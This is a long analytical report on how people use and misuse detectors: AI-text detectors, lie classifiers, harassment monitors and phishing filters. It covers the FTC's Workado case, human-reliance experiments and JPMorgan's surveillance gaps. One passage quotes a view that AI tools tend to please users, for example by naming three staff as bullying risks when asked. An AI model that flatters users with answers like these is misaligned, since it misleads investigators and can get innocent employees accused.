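In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, a company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) gives a likely reason. The complaint alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. A buyer who accepted the 98% figure would have had no reason to suspect this.

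According to the same analysis, the 53% is the share of non-academic AI-written text that the model classified correctly. This is recall, so the comparison with a coin toss holds only if the detector also misclassified about half of human-written text. If it never flagged a human writer, its accuracy on an even mix of texts would have been about 77%. That would still be far below the advertised figure, but the detector would be much safer for honest applicants than a coin toss, which would wrongly flag about half of them.

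The FTC finalized its order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The order settled allegations that no court had ruled on. It binds only Workado, so buyers of other detectors still have to ask what text a vendor used to test its detector.

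Telling people how accurate a detector is may increase their trust in it, even when the accuracy is poor. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, paid online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the reviews were fake, and a classifier labelled 87% of all the reviews correctly. Workers were right 51% of the time on their own, 62% when they saw the classifier's prediction, and 75% when they were also told that it was 87% accurate.

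Lai and Tan then told other groups that the classifier was less accurate than it was. Even workers who read that it was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, did significantly better than workers who saw no figure, because they followed its verdicts more often. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed the effect. Highlighting random words in the review also made people follow the verdict more often. A recruiter glancing at a percentage on a screen may be no more careful than these workers, who earned five cents a review plus a small bonus, though people who spend a company's money presumably are.

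### People who ask for a verdict usually follow it

Experiments on detecting lies in text offer the closest test of how people use a detector that accuses somebody. In the most informative one, *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. A classifier trained and tested on 1,536 statements was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also called 47% of the true statements lies.

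Another 2,040 people each read one statement and decided whether it was true, earning a £0.50 bonus if they were correct. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. One group judged without the classifier, and another always saw its verdict. A third group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and 31% did.

| | No classifier | Verdict shown to everyone | People who bought the verdict |
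|---|---|---|---|
| Accused the writer of lying | 19% | 30% | 58% |
| Followed a verdict of "lie" | – | 40% | 85% |
| Followed a verdict of "truth" | – | 87% | 94% |
| Judged correctly | 46% | 56% | 58% |

Without the classifier, people made few accusations even though they knew that half the statements were lies. Those who bought its verdict nearly always followed it when it labelled a statement a lie, although 37% of those labels were wrong. They may still have been wise to follow it, since unaided judgement was no better than guessing.

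To check whether the buyers were simply more suspicious people, von Schenk and colleagues let a fourth group ask for the verdict but never gave it to them. In that group, 28% of those who asked made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was much smaller than the effect of receiving a verdict.

Many of the people who saw the verdict without asking may have ignored it, although the group seems to have trusted the classifier more when its verdict was "truth". Someone who ignores the verdicts and believes 80% of all statements will still agree with 80% of "truth" verdicts and 20% of "lie" verdicts. Von Schenk and colleagues calculate that their results fit a group in which about 30% would have asked for the verdict and followed it, and the rest ignored it.

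A recruiter who pastes a letter into a detector has chosen to consult it, perhaps because the letter already seemed suspicious, and will probably accept the answer. An HR reviewer who receives alerts every morning did not ask for them. The recruiter may therefore be more likely to follow a wrong flag, and the reviewer more likely to ignore a correct one.

### People who overrule a better judge

People's own judgement can also remove most of the benefit of a classifier. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020), 586 people judged true and false statements about plans for the coming week by moving a slider between "certainly truthful" and "certainly deceptive". For some, the slider started at a classifier's score and they could move it anywhere, while others could move it by at most ten points out of 100.

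| | Correct overall | Lies caught | True statements believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who were free to overrule the classifier did about as well as people who never saw its score. They mostly moved the slider towards "truthful", and further for lies than for true statements.

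The share of truthful people whom these judges suspected fell from 40% to 24%, and an employer might accept more missed lies in return for fewer false accusations. But the judges also suspected only 25% of the liars, so their suspicion was almost useless for telling liars from truthful people.

The results are also evidence against routinely sending doubtful cases to people. On 180 statements that the classifier scored between 0.4 and 0.6, it was right 62% of the time, while people who could overrule it were right 55% of the time. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would spot implausible details, such as a plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which it doesn't serve. But the people judging the statements knew nothing about the writers and couldn't ask them questions.

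Nobody had told these judges how accurate the classifier was. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that information would help. The 373 participants read statements about operations, car accidents and missed deadlines at work, along with verdicts from an invented AI. The AI was right 54% of the time for half of the participants and 89% of the time for the other half. A slider showed each verdict and the AI's confidence in it, and participants answered on an identical slider.

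Participants stayed closer to the better AI's verdicts than to the weaker AI's. When the AI judged a statement to be a lie, they moved its verdict towards "truthful" by an average of 17 points out of 100 for the better AI and 22 for the weaker one. When it judged a statement to be truthful, they moved its verdict towards "lie" by 3 points for the better AI and 8 for the weaker one.

Participants using the better AI still did much worse than the AI did alone. Loconte and colleagues measured how often a judge would rate a random true statement as more truthful than a random lie. The better AI alone scored 0.90, but participants using it scored 0.76. Participants using the weaker AI scored 0.57, which was not significantly better than that AI's 0.54.

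Loconte and colleagues predicted that people would stick more closely to the better AI when it was more confident. Instead, people departed further from confident verdicts, above all from confident accusations. The researchers interpret this as an aversion to highly confident AI, but people would produce much the same pattern if they simply averaged the AI's estimate with their own. Suppose someone rates a statement at 65 on a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth), then moves halfway towards the AI's rating. They will end up 30 points away from a confident accusation at 5, 15 points away from a confident "truthful" verdict at 95, and only 10 points away from a hesitant accusation at 45. People who lean towards believing others could therefore seem to reject confident accusations even if the AI's confidence doesn't put them off.

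It would also have been reasonable for people to distrust the AI's stated confidence. Loconte and colleagues assigned confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one. An AI that is often nearly certain but right only 54% of the time is badly calibrated, and people should discount its verdicts. The stronger finding is that people also did much worse than an AI they knew to be 89% accurate.

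The study had other limits. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the researchers excluded 120 people from the analysis, nearly all for failing attention checks. When the researchers included them, they no longer found evidence that the AI's accuracy changed how people responded to its confidence.

### What telling people a tool's quality changed

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of disclosing an AI advisor's accuracy, using advisors that ranged from poor to fairly good. The 545 American participants read transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. They made their own guesses on five transcripts, then saw the AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI had been right about one, two or three of the five, and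 half the participants learned how many.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, not told its accuracy | Switched, told its accuracy | Change in own accuracy, not told | Change in own accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | No real change |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often however accurate it was. On average, they expected it to be right about 60% of the time. Telling people the accuracy therefore made them rely less on the two weaker AIs but made little difference with the best one, which was about as accurate as they had assumed.

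The evidence that disclosure changed how much people relied on the AI is stronger than the evidence that it improved their answers. With the worst AI, the informed and uninformed groups finished with nearly the same accuracy, 25% and 26%. The uninformed group lost five points because it had started higher. The two-point changes with the middle AI could easily be due to chance.

Participants also relied too little on the best AI, even when they were told its accuracy. Those who knew it was right 60% of the time could have matched it by always accepting its guess, but their final answers were right only 46% of the time. Their own first guesses on those transcripts were right about 37% of the time, but their average confidence in them was about 60%, so their own judgement seemed to them as good as the AI's.

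If an employer publishes a detector's error rates, staff may therefore stop trusting a bad detector, but they may still overrule a good one unless they also learn how often they are right themselves. Participants in this experiment were also told the AI's exact accuracy on the five cases in front of them, which is more than any vendor could offer.

### Why people follow in one case and resist in another

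The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether people trust detectors too much or too little. Part of the difference comes from whether people chose to see the detector's verdict. The people who nearly always followed the classifier had paid to see its verdict, and they were more likely to pay if they thought it was better than they were or made few false accusations. Most participants in the other studies saw a verdict they hadn't asked for. Paying may also make people more committed to using the verdict. Von Schenk and colleagues tested only one price, but they suggest that a free tool might attract more users who follow it less.

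Another explanation comes from the communication researcher Timothy Levine, whose truth-default theory is that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This assumption is usually sensible because most of what people hear is true, but it works badly in an experiment where half the statements are lies. The theory would explain why people judging without a classifier accused so few writers of lying, and why those who could overrule one caught so few liars.

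Accusing somebody also does social harm to the accused, and to the accuser if the accusation turns out to be wrong. Skitka's students tended to side with whichever source recommended action, but shutting down a reactor doesn't involve accusing anyone of lying. The experiments give only mixed support for this explanation. People who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no less likely to buy a verdict. Participants in the study by Loconte and colleagues softened accusations even though nobody had told them that the writer would face consequences.

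Inflated self-confidence probably explains the game-show results best. Participants knew that exactly one of the three contestants was telling the truth, so assuming honesty was little help, yet they still made too little use of the best AI. In the study by Loconte and colleagues, people who thought they could beat the AI also departed further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). But people don't always overrate themselves. When Lai and Tan asked workers how many hotel reviews they had judged correctly, about 18% guessed too high and 40% too low.

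### How far these participants resemble managers

Most of these participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Those in von Schenk's main experiment spent about four minutes on it, earned an average of £1.93 and judged one statement by a stranger. A manager may have worked with the accused employee for years and may have to keep doing so. The employee can answer back or file a complaint, which could make a manager even more reluctant to accuse. But a manager who ignores a flag may later have to explain why, a risk that no participant faced.

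Managers are probably no better than these participants at telling from text alone whether someone is lying. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research in which experience, such as that of police officers, did not significantly improve detection. Managers may accuse outsiders more readily. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that organisations may first use lie detectors on other companies, because suspecting outsiders is more acceptable than suspecting colleagues. A recruiter might likewise find it easier to reject an unknown applicant over an AI-text score than to accuse a coworker.

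The finding that people ruin a classifier's accuracy applies best when those people have only the text and little skill at judging it. A recruiter deciding whether a cover letter sounds like a chatbot is in roughly that position. The finding applies less to a harassment reviewer, who can gather information the detector doesn't have. The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to either job, because about half the statements in most of the experiments were lies, and the share of real cases among the items an employer checks may be very different.

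### Confidence in spotting AI text by eye

Some recruiters don't use a detector because they think they can recognise AI writing themselves. Milička, Marklová and colleagues tested this ability with 254 native Czech speakers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025). Each participant saw 17 pairs of short passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and chose the human one. Half learned after every pair whether they had been right.

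People without feedback chose correctly 55.4% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. When they rated their confidence seven out of seven, they were right less than half the time. They seem to have had firm but mistaken ideas about AI writing. In particular, they tended to assume the passage they found easier to read was the human one.

People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time and improved as they went along. Their average confidence was about the same as the other group's (4.2 against 4.3), but they were now usually right when they felt sure. They seem to have learned from the feedback when to be confident, rather than to be less confident overall.

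The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and their task was easier than a recruiter's, because a recruiter sees one letter at a time with no human-written version beside it. Recruiters also rarely get this kind of feedback, so they may feel that every rejection was correct.

A survey by BambooHR, which sells HR software, suggests that many American workers are overconfident too, though its headline exaggerates the problem. *Think You Can Spot AI?* reports that 79% of 1,500 American adults believed they could spot AI-written text, but only 30% correctly classified all four samples in a test, two written by AI and two by people. BambooHR concludes that most people can't detect AI.

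Someone guessing at random would get all four right one time in 16, or one time in six if they knew that two samples were by AI. BambooHR doesn't report whether participants knew this, but 30% is well above chance either way. If everyone had the same ability and judged each sample independently, 30% would correspond to about 74% accuracy per sample, because 0.74⁴ is about 0.30.

BambooHR also describes 47% of people as overconfident without defining what counted as failing the test. Failing can't have meant getting at least one of the four samples wrong, because then 32% would have been both confident and successful, and only 30% got all four right. The survey is reasonable evidence that people's confidence exceeds their ability, but not that they have no ability. Even at 74% accuracy, a recruiter relying on instinct would make far more mistakes than the best detectors.

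## What happens when a detector misses something

When a detector misses a real case, no alert prompts anyone to review it, and the person who wrote the message is unlikely to point out the mistake. False alarms are usually noticed, for example when a reviewer sees that a flagged message is a joke or an employee objects to a warning. An employer can therefore spend years correcting false alarms while learning almost nothing about what the detector misses.

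Employers learn about some of the misconduct a detector misses, for example when an employee complains or a phishing email leads to a theft, but often they learn about it late. Unless somebody then checks how the detector scored the messages involved, the employer will record the misconduct but not the detector's failure to catch it.

### Why the employer's records look reassuring

Reviewers' decisions on flagged messages measure a detector's precision but not its recall. The 110 cases that the hypothetical bank's detector misses every day would not appear in the bank's reports.

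Trends are misleading for the same reason. Suppose an employer has 100 cases of harassment in a year, all in its chat system. Its detector has a recall of 80%, and reviewers confirm all 80 of the cases it flags. The next year they confirm only 40. Any of these changes could explain the drop:

| What changed | Real cases | Cases in the chat system | Recall on those cases | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
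| Harassment halved | 50 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| The employer raised the threshold | 100 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Half the harassment moved to private phones | 100 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

A manager who sees only the last column might congratulate the HR department in all three cases. The employer can check whether it changed the threshold, but it has no record of what staff do on their own phones.

Misses can also carry over into the next detector. Prasanna Tambe, who studies AI in human resources at the Wharton School, told McQuater in *Tackling toxicity* that a single organisation has few examples of harassment for a system to learn from. If an employer takes its examples from past flags, they will mostly be the kinds of harassment the old detector could already recognise. If it also labels every unflagged message as harmless, including the sales manager's dinner invitation, the new detector learns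 to miss messages like it.

### Where misses come from

Sometimes the classifier checks a message but mislabels it, as the classifiers in *SoftHateBench* did with most of the indirect abuse. Even accurate detectors do this occasionally. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 381 emails and reported 97.25% detection accuracy with no false positives. Every error was therefore a miss, so the model missed at least 2.75% of the phishing emails. Newer models may do better, but at that rate a company that received 10,000 phishing emails would still let at least 275 through.

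Older systems that match words against a list can't find a phrase that isn't on the list. An executive at Global Relay makes this point in RTInsights' *Using AI to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Compliance* (2025). Global Relay sells a newer alternative, but the limitation follows from how word lists work.

A detector can also miss a real case because its score, though fairly high, falls below the threshold. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, note that companies often make their email filters permissive to avoid too many false positives. Some email programs deliver the doubtful emails with a warning. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these emails, but not phishing that the classifier scores as harmless.

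A detector also misses everything that happens in person or on a channel it doesn't scan. A vendor's recall figure leaves this out, because the vendor tests the detector only on text that the detector receives:

share of all cases found = share of cases on monitored channels × recall on those channels

If 40 out of 100 harassment cases leave evidence on monitored channels, a detector that catches 80% of those will find 32 of the 100. In finance, RTInsights describes a senior managing director who discussed investment advice with colleagues on an unapproved platform, and puts regulators' fines for incomplete records at more than $3 billion since 2021. The fines are good evidence that a lot of business conversation happens outside the channels employers monitor, but they don't show how much of it was misconduct. A firm can break record-keeping rules even if every missing message is innocent.

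Finally, people may change their wording or channel because they know about the detector. Heledd Straker, a workforce specialist at PA Consulting, told McQuater that people behave differently when they think somebody is watching, so harassers could become less visible. The sales manager could phone the junior colleague instead. Straker's claim is plausible, but it's an opinion, and monitoring might also persuade some harassers to stop. The off-channel fines don't prove that bankers were avoiding detection, because some may have used private apps only for convenience. The evidence is stronger for applicants who disguise AI-written text, as in the humanizer test by Karr and colleagues.

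A better classifier will catch more of the misconduct in the messages it reads, including some that people have reworded to avoid detection, but it can't catch misconduct that takes place over the phone.

### How a lack of flags can count against a complainant

Suppose the junior colleague tells HR that the manager has asked for dates in person and hinted at consequences for refusing. The HR officer thinks there is a 50% chance this is true, then searches the monitoring system and finds no flags. The officer should still think the chance is 50%, because the detector could not have flagged in-person conversations whether or not they happened. A lack of flags can count against a complaint only to the extent that the alleged conduct would have appeared in monitored messages.

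The officer would learn much more by reading the manager's messages, which include the dinner invitation. Roxanne Petraeus of Ethena told HCAMag that she would almost certainly reject AI monitoring for bullying at her own company, but that using AI to investigate an existing complaint is appropriate. AI can help if the investigator uses it to find messages relevant to the complaint instead of checking for old flags.

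Doubting people who complain is especially harmful if few people complain. Temple University's Fox School of Business describes verbal and other non-physical harassment of women as "dramatically underreported", but gives no figure. HCAMag cites an April 2026 Harris Poll in which two thirds of more than 1,300 American workers said they had left a job because of a toxic boss. Some of them presumably left without complaining, but HCAMag doesn't say how many, and a toxic boss isn't necessarily a harasser.

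Under-reporting is a good argument for using a detector, which can raise a case before anyone complains. Leora Eisenstadt, a legal scholar at the Fox School, worries that employees could lose their voice and agency. She also argues that relying fully on such software doesn't fix the underlying problems in workplace culture. A manager who notices that an employee seems uncomfortable around a colleague might assume that the software would have caught anything serious. These concerns are reasonable, but the Fox School offers no data on whether complaints fell, or whether HR departments believed complainants less, after an employer installed a detector. Researchers have studied similar effects more closely in phishing, where they can count what people miss.

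### Whether phishing filters make staff less careful

A filter makes phishing emails rarer, so the low-prevalence effect could make staff worse at spotting the ones that get through. In *Hacking The Human*, participants dealt with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Each attack was significantly more likely to succeed when only 1% of the emails were attacks. *Hacking The Human* calls this side effect of filtering a "prevalence paradox".

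Filtering can still be useful despite this paradox. A participant would face 60 attacks at a rate of 20%, but only three at 1%. Even if all three succeeded, the participant would be worse off with the filter only if they would have caught more than 95% of the 60 attacks without it.

A filter may also make people feel protected. In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), 68% of participants tended to feel that an email was safe when it included security-related information, such as a privacy statement. Some trusted emails that mentioned a scan by an outside tool, and one was reassured by the name Forcepoint without knowing what it was. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) also reports that scanning notices give people a sense of security. An attacker can type such a notice into a phishing email, so it isn't evidence that any filter has checked the message. These findings don't measure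 how many more attacks succeed as a result.

Lain and colleagues ran a 15-month field study of more than 14,000 employees at a large company. The company sent them simulated phishing emails, and half the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. Of those who later remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails".

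Lain and colleagues suggest a false sense of security as one possible explanation. Some employees may have thought the page meant the company had protected them from a real attack. The study is strong evidence that this kind of voluntary training failed, but weaker evidence about filters, because it didn't compare employees with and without a filter.

In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018), some participants read how reliable a phishing aid was, and some received feedback as they used it. The description increased only participants' stated trust in the aid. Feedback brought both their stated trust and their behaviour closer to the aid's actual reliability. A notice from IT that the filter stops 99% of phishing may therefore make staff feel safer without changing their behaviour much. Staff rarely get the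 feedback that would help, because nobody tells them which of the emails they ignored were attacks.

The tool's actual accuracy seems to matter more. SoS-VO's *Phishing for Billions* describes research by Steelman, Schuetz and Syler in which people relied more on anti-phishing tools that were more accurate. That may be reasonable, since a more accurate tool deserves more trust. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an experiment with 865 people in which greater accuracy brought people's trust in a phishing-website detector closer to what it deserved. Their trust matched the detector's quality less well when a mistake would have had more severe consequences.

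People can also become less accurate when they follow a tool's mistakes. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) gave 489 people either generic advice, perfect advice about each email, or realistic advice about each email that was sometimes wrong. Advice about each email helped more than generic advice, but errors in it could make people less accurate.

An AI assistant may reduce false alarms without reducing misses, or the reverse. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that an assistant built on Llama 2, an early open model, helped 34 people raise fewer false alarms about phishing. In a separate task, an assistant built on GPT-4 helped 24 people miss fewer network intrusions. The intrusion assistant had instructions to treat every event as potentially malicious and to minimise misses, which may partly explain the difference.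 Each person judged only three emails with the phishing assistant, so that result needs repeating. Participants also accepted confident answers more readily, whether or not the answers were right.

Risk homeostasis, a broader theory, holds that people take more risks when a safety measure makes them feel protected. Jardine tested a version of it in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* with a survey of 1,072 people and found some support. But a survey like this can't easily show whether antivirus software makes people take more risks or risk-takers are more likely to buy it.

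There is good reason to think that people become worse at spotting attacks as attacks become rarer, and that signs of protection make them feel safer. The evidence that a filter makes the same person less careful with the same email is weaker.

### Why phishing misses are easier to correct

Attackers often send the same phishing email to many employees, so one alert employee can expose an attack that the filter missed. Lain and colleagues tested this by adding a button for reporting suspicious emails. In the last five months of the study, employees reported real phishing emails 918 times. The researchers searched for similar emails and traced 252 large campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

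Most employees reported only a small share of the simulated phishing emails they received. Those who used computers frequently for varied work reported 22%, and those who used them only for specialised, repetitive tasks reported 7.6%. But if 100 employees receive the same email and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9^100, or less than one in 30,000. The real chance is higher because a very convincing email would fool many of them at once.

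When a harassing message has only one recipient, the same 10% chance of a report leaves a 90% chance that nobody else finds out. The recipient also risks more by reporting it than someone who reports a suspicious email.

### How JPMorgan missed billions of orders

In 2024, three American regulators penalised JPMorgan over gaps in its trade surveillance system, which checks orders and trades for signs of market manipulation. Although the system monitored trading data rather than staff messages, the case shows that a detector's misses can go unnoticed for a long time.

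The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, gives the fullest account. Its *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024) reports that the bank failed to check more than 99% of order messages on one American exchange between 2014 and 2021. The unchecked messages numbered in the billions, and JPMorgan said they came largely from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange. Gaps of varying sizes in the bank's checks affected at least 30 trading venues worldwide.

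The software never received these orders because JPMorgan had failed to set up some of its data feeds properly. Every quarter, the bank checked whether some of its surveillance data were complete, but it left out data that came directly from exchanges because it assumed they came from a "golden source" and didn't need testing. It discovered the gaps in June 2021, while connecting to a new exchange.

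By then, JPMorgan had also given the CFTC a misleading picture of its surveillance, apparently without knowing it. In September 2020, the bank settled charges that included spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead other traders. In the settlement, it described improvements to its surveillance and told the CFTC that its systems covered more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The bank maintains that it was unaware of the gaps in its surveillance at the time. CFTC commissioner Johnson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, concluded that these enhancements had failed, "shrouding continuing compliance and supervision failures".

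The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million (*In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.*). The Federal Reserve (2024) fined it about $98.2 million. The CFTC's penalty was $200 million, but it credited $100 million of what the bank paid the other two regulators, so the total was about $448 million. JPMorgan admitted the CFTC's account of the gaps and their causes, but neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

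The OCC (2024) also required an independent assessment of the surveillance programme, and told the bank to seek its non-objection before adding trading venues. It lifted its order in March 2026. PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade* quotes the OCC's finding that the bank's safety and soundness no longer required the order. The OCC didn't elaborate, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

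Neither the CFTC nor the OCC found that anyone had used the unchecked orders to manipulate a market. The CFTC can penalise poor supervision without proving misconduct, and it ordered the bank to review the affected trading and report any misconduct it found. It isn't clear how much harm the gaps did. The bank, one of the world's largest and already under scrutiny for market manipulation, took seven years to notice that it was checking almost none of the orders on one exchange.

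### When an imperfect detector is still worth having

A detector that misses many cases can still find some that nobody would have reported. Christopher To of Rutgers told HCAMag that a manager may be pleasant to most people in person and behave very differently towards one colleague in private messages. Software can follow that manager's messages to several subordinates over years, which no single colleague could do.

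Whether this is a net gain depends on how many cases people stop finding once they have the detector. Let *h* be the share of cases that people find without a detector, *d* the share that the detector finds, and *h*′ the share of the detector's misses that people then find. If reviewers accept every correct flag,

combined recall = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*′

The combination is better than people alone if

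*h*′ > (*h* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

Adding a detector that finds more cases than people do always increases the total number found, even if people stop looking altogether. If the detector finds fewer cases than people do, the gain can disappear when people become less vigilant.

The two examples below show the difference. The human figure for phishing comes from *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), in which people caught 74.7% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of legitimate ones. The 95% for the phishing detector is a round number slightly below the accuracy of the model tested on 381 emails. Both starting figures for harassment are invented.

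| | People alone | Detector alone | Combined, if people stay as careful | Combined, if people find half as large a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing** | 75% | 95% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| **Harassment** | 30% | 10% | 37% | 23.5% |

A phishing filter is worth having however careless people become, because the filter alone catches more phishing emails than people do. The emails that get past a filter are usually sophisticated, as Saka and colleagues point out, so staff would probably catch fewer than 75% of them even if they stayed just as careful.

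With the detector, an employer finds seven more of every 100 harassment cases if people report as much as before. That gain disappears if people find only about 22% of the cases it misses, down from 30%. A drop of that size could happen if some staff assumed the software was already dealing with the problem, or if HR turned away a few complainants because the software had flagged nothing.

The 37% figure also holds only if people are just as likely to report the cases the detector finds as those it misses. If nobody would have reported any of the detector's ten cases, the combined figure could be as high as 40%. If people would have reported all ten anyway, it would stay at 30%, and any loss of vigilance would leave the employer worse off than without the detector. To measure what its detector contributes, an employer should count the confirmed cases that nobody had complained about, because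 the total number of confirmed flags includes cases it would have learned of anyway.

The cases may also differ in seriousness. Finding seven more people who send crude jokes would not make up for losing seven complaints about sexual assault, which is unlikely to appear in chat messages.

Even a small drop in reporting could matter. At the wholesale brokers in the FCA survey, surveillance tools discovered 10% of the known incidents, and the rest were found in other ways. If monitoring had also reduced the number found in other ways by 10%, it would have added nothing to the total. Nothing in the survey suggests that this happened, but a firm with only a few incidents a year would have trouble noticing such a drop.

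## How employers turn a flag into a decision, and what the law requires

A flag usually affects an employee only after several people have acted on it. A reviewer decides whether to pass the flag on, an investigator gathers evidence, a manager chooses a sanction, and the employee may appeal. In a small firm, one person may do most of this in an afternoon. Anyone handling the flag can notice that it was wrong or start treating a probability as an established fact.

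### How much a second opinion is worth

When a reviewer passes cases on, they become more likely to be real only if the reviewer passes on a larger share of the real cases than of the false alarms:

odds after a step = odds before it × (share of real cases passed on / share of false alarms passed on)

At the hypothetical bank, the detector flags 440 real cases and raises 5,499 false alarms a day. Suppose, using invented percentages, that reviewers forward 70% of the real cases and 10% of the false alarms to investigators, who then uphold 90% of the real cases they receive and 20% of the false alarms.

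| | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After the detector** | 440 | 5,499 | 7% |
| **After the reviewers** | 308 | 550 | 36% |
| **After the investigators** | 277 | 110 | 72% |

Even after two fairly careful checks, more than a quarter of the upheld cases would be false. If the investigators upheld every case they received, the share of real cases would stay at 36%, but each file would contain a flag, a referral and a finding. A manager could mistake these for three independent pieces of evidence, even though the finding added no evidence.

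The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common AI writing is. It was common among the 2025 admissions essays, where probably only about one in a hundred of GPTZero's high-confidence flags was wrong, so the people handling those flags had far fewer mistakes to catch.

### What could push a weak case forward

The 8 a.m. joke scored 0.85. If the reviewer's referral reads "threat, 85%", a manager may think there is an 85% chance that the employee threatened someone, and may never learn that six colleagues were complaining about the same meeting. Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews is good evidence that seeing a bare figure can make a person follow a classifier more. But its participants didn't pass the figure on to colleagues, so the idea that caveats get lost as a referral moves up an organisation is only a conjecture.

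The consequences of a mistake may also differ for the reviewer and the employer. Suppose a reviewer expects 20 times as much trouble for clearing a real harasser as for referring an innocent colleague. That reviewer is better off referring any case with more than a one in 21 chance of being real, or about 5%. At the bank, where 7% of flags are real, this would mean referring the average flag without reading it. Roxanne Petraeus's worry that an employer can't simply dismiss a flag is consistent with this, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Skitka's student participants tended to side with whichever source recommended action, while people judging possible lies tended to soften the AI's accusations. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of false alarms may also close real cases too quickly. Whether reviewers refer too many cases or too few probably depends on which mistake gets them into trouble.

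A target for closing cases could make either mistake more common. The closest evidence comes from the pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues. Under time pressure, they gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight, but the pressure didn't change how often they abandoned correct judgements. There seems to be no comparable test of deadlines in an HR department.

Investigators can go wrong by starting with a suspect. Petraeus told HCAMag that if she asked an AI tool for her company's three biggest bullying risks, it would name three people, because such tools tend to produce answers that please the user. Any tool that ranks staff has a similar problem, since someone always ranks highest, even if nobody is a bully. An investigator given three names might then mistake ordinary bluntness for evidence of bullying.

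By the time a manager decides, several people have handled the case, and each may assume that another checked it. Students in Skitka's research followed more wrong instructions when they felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility, but adding a second crew member made no difference. In Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *As AI makes workplace decisions, who's actually accountable?*, Helena Almeida, a lawyer at the payroll company ADP Canada, says people shift from reviewing to approving because AI output arrives instantly and looks polished, so they stop questioning it. Her opinion is plausible, but her company sells HR software and the article offers no measurements.

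A manager will find it harder to check a referral if the file doesn't explain the reasons for it. Moosmann and colleagues tested security analysts who were usually right but often couldn't explain why. Nobody seems to have measured whether HR reviewers write equally poor explanations. If they do, the manager will find little in the file except the score.

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the employee learns what evidence the accusation is based on and someone with authority reviews it again. The employee who joked about murder can point to the rest of the conversation, but a writer accused of using AI has to show how they produced the text, which may be impossible if no drafts survive.

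### People accused on the strength of software

In June 2024, Thomas Germain's Gizmodo article "AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway" described freelance writers who had lost work after detectors flagged writing they said was their own. Outsiders can rarely verify such accounts, and the accounts can't show how often this happens. But they do show that freelancers may lose income over a detector score with little process, because a client can stop sending them work without an investigation or an appeal, and often without giving a reason.

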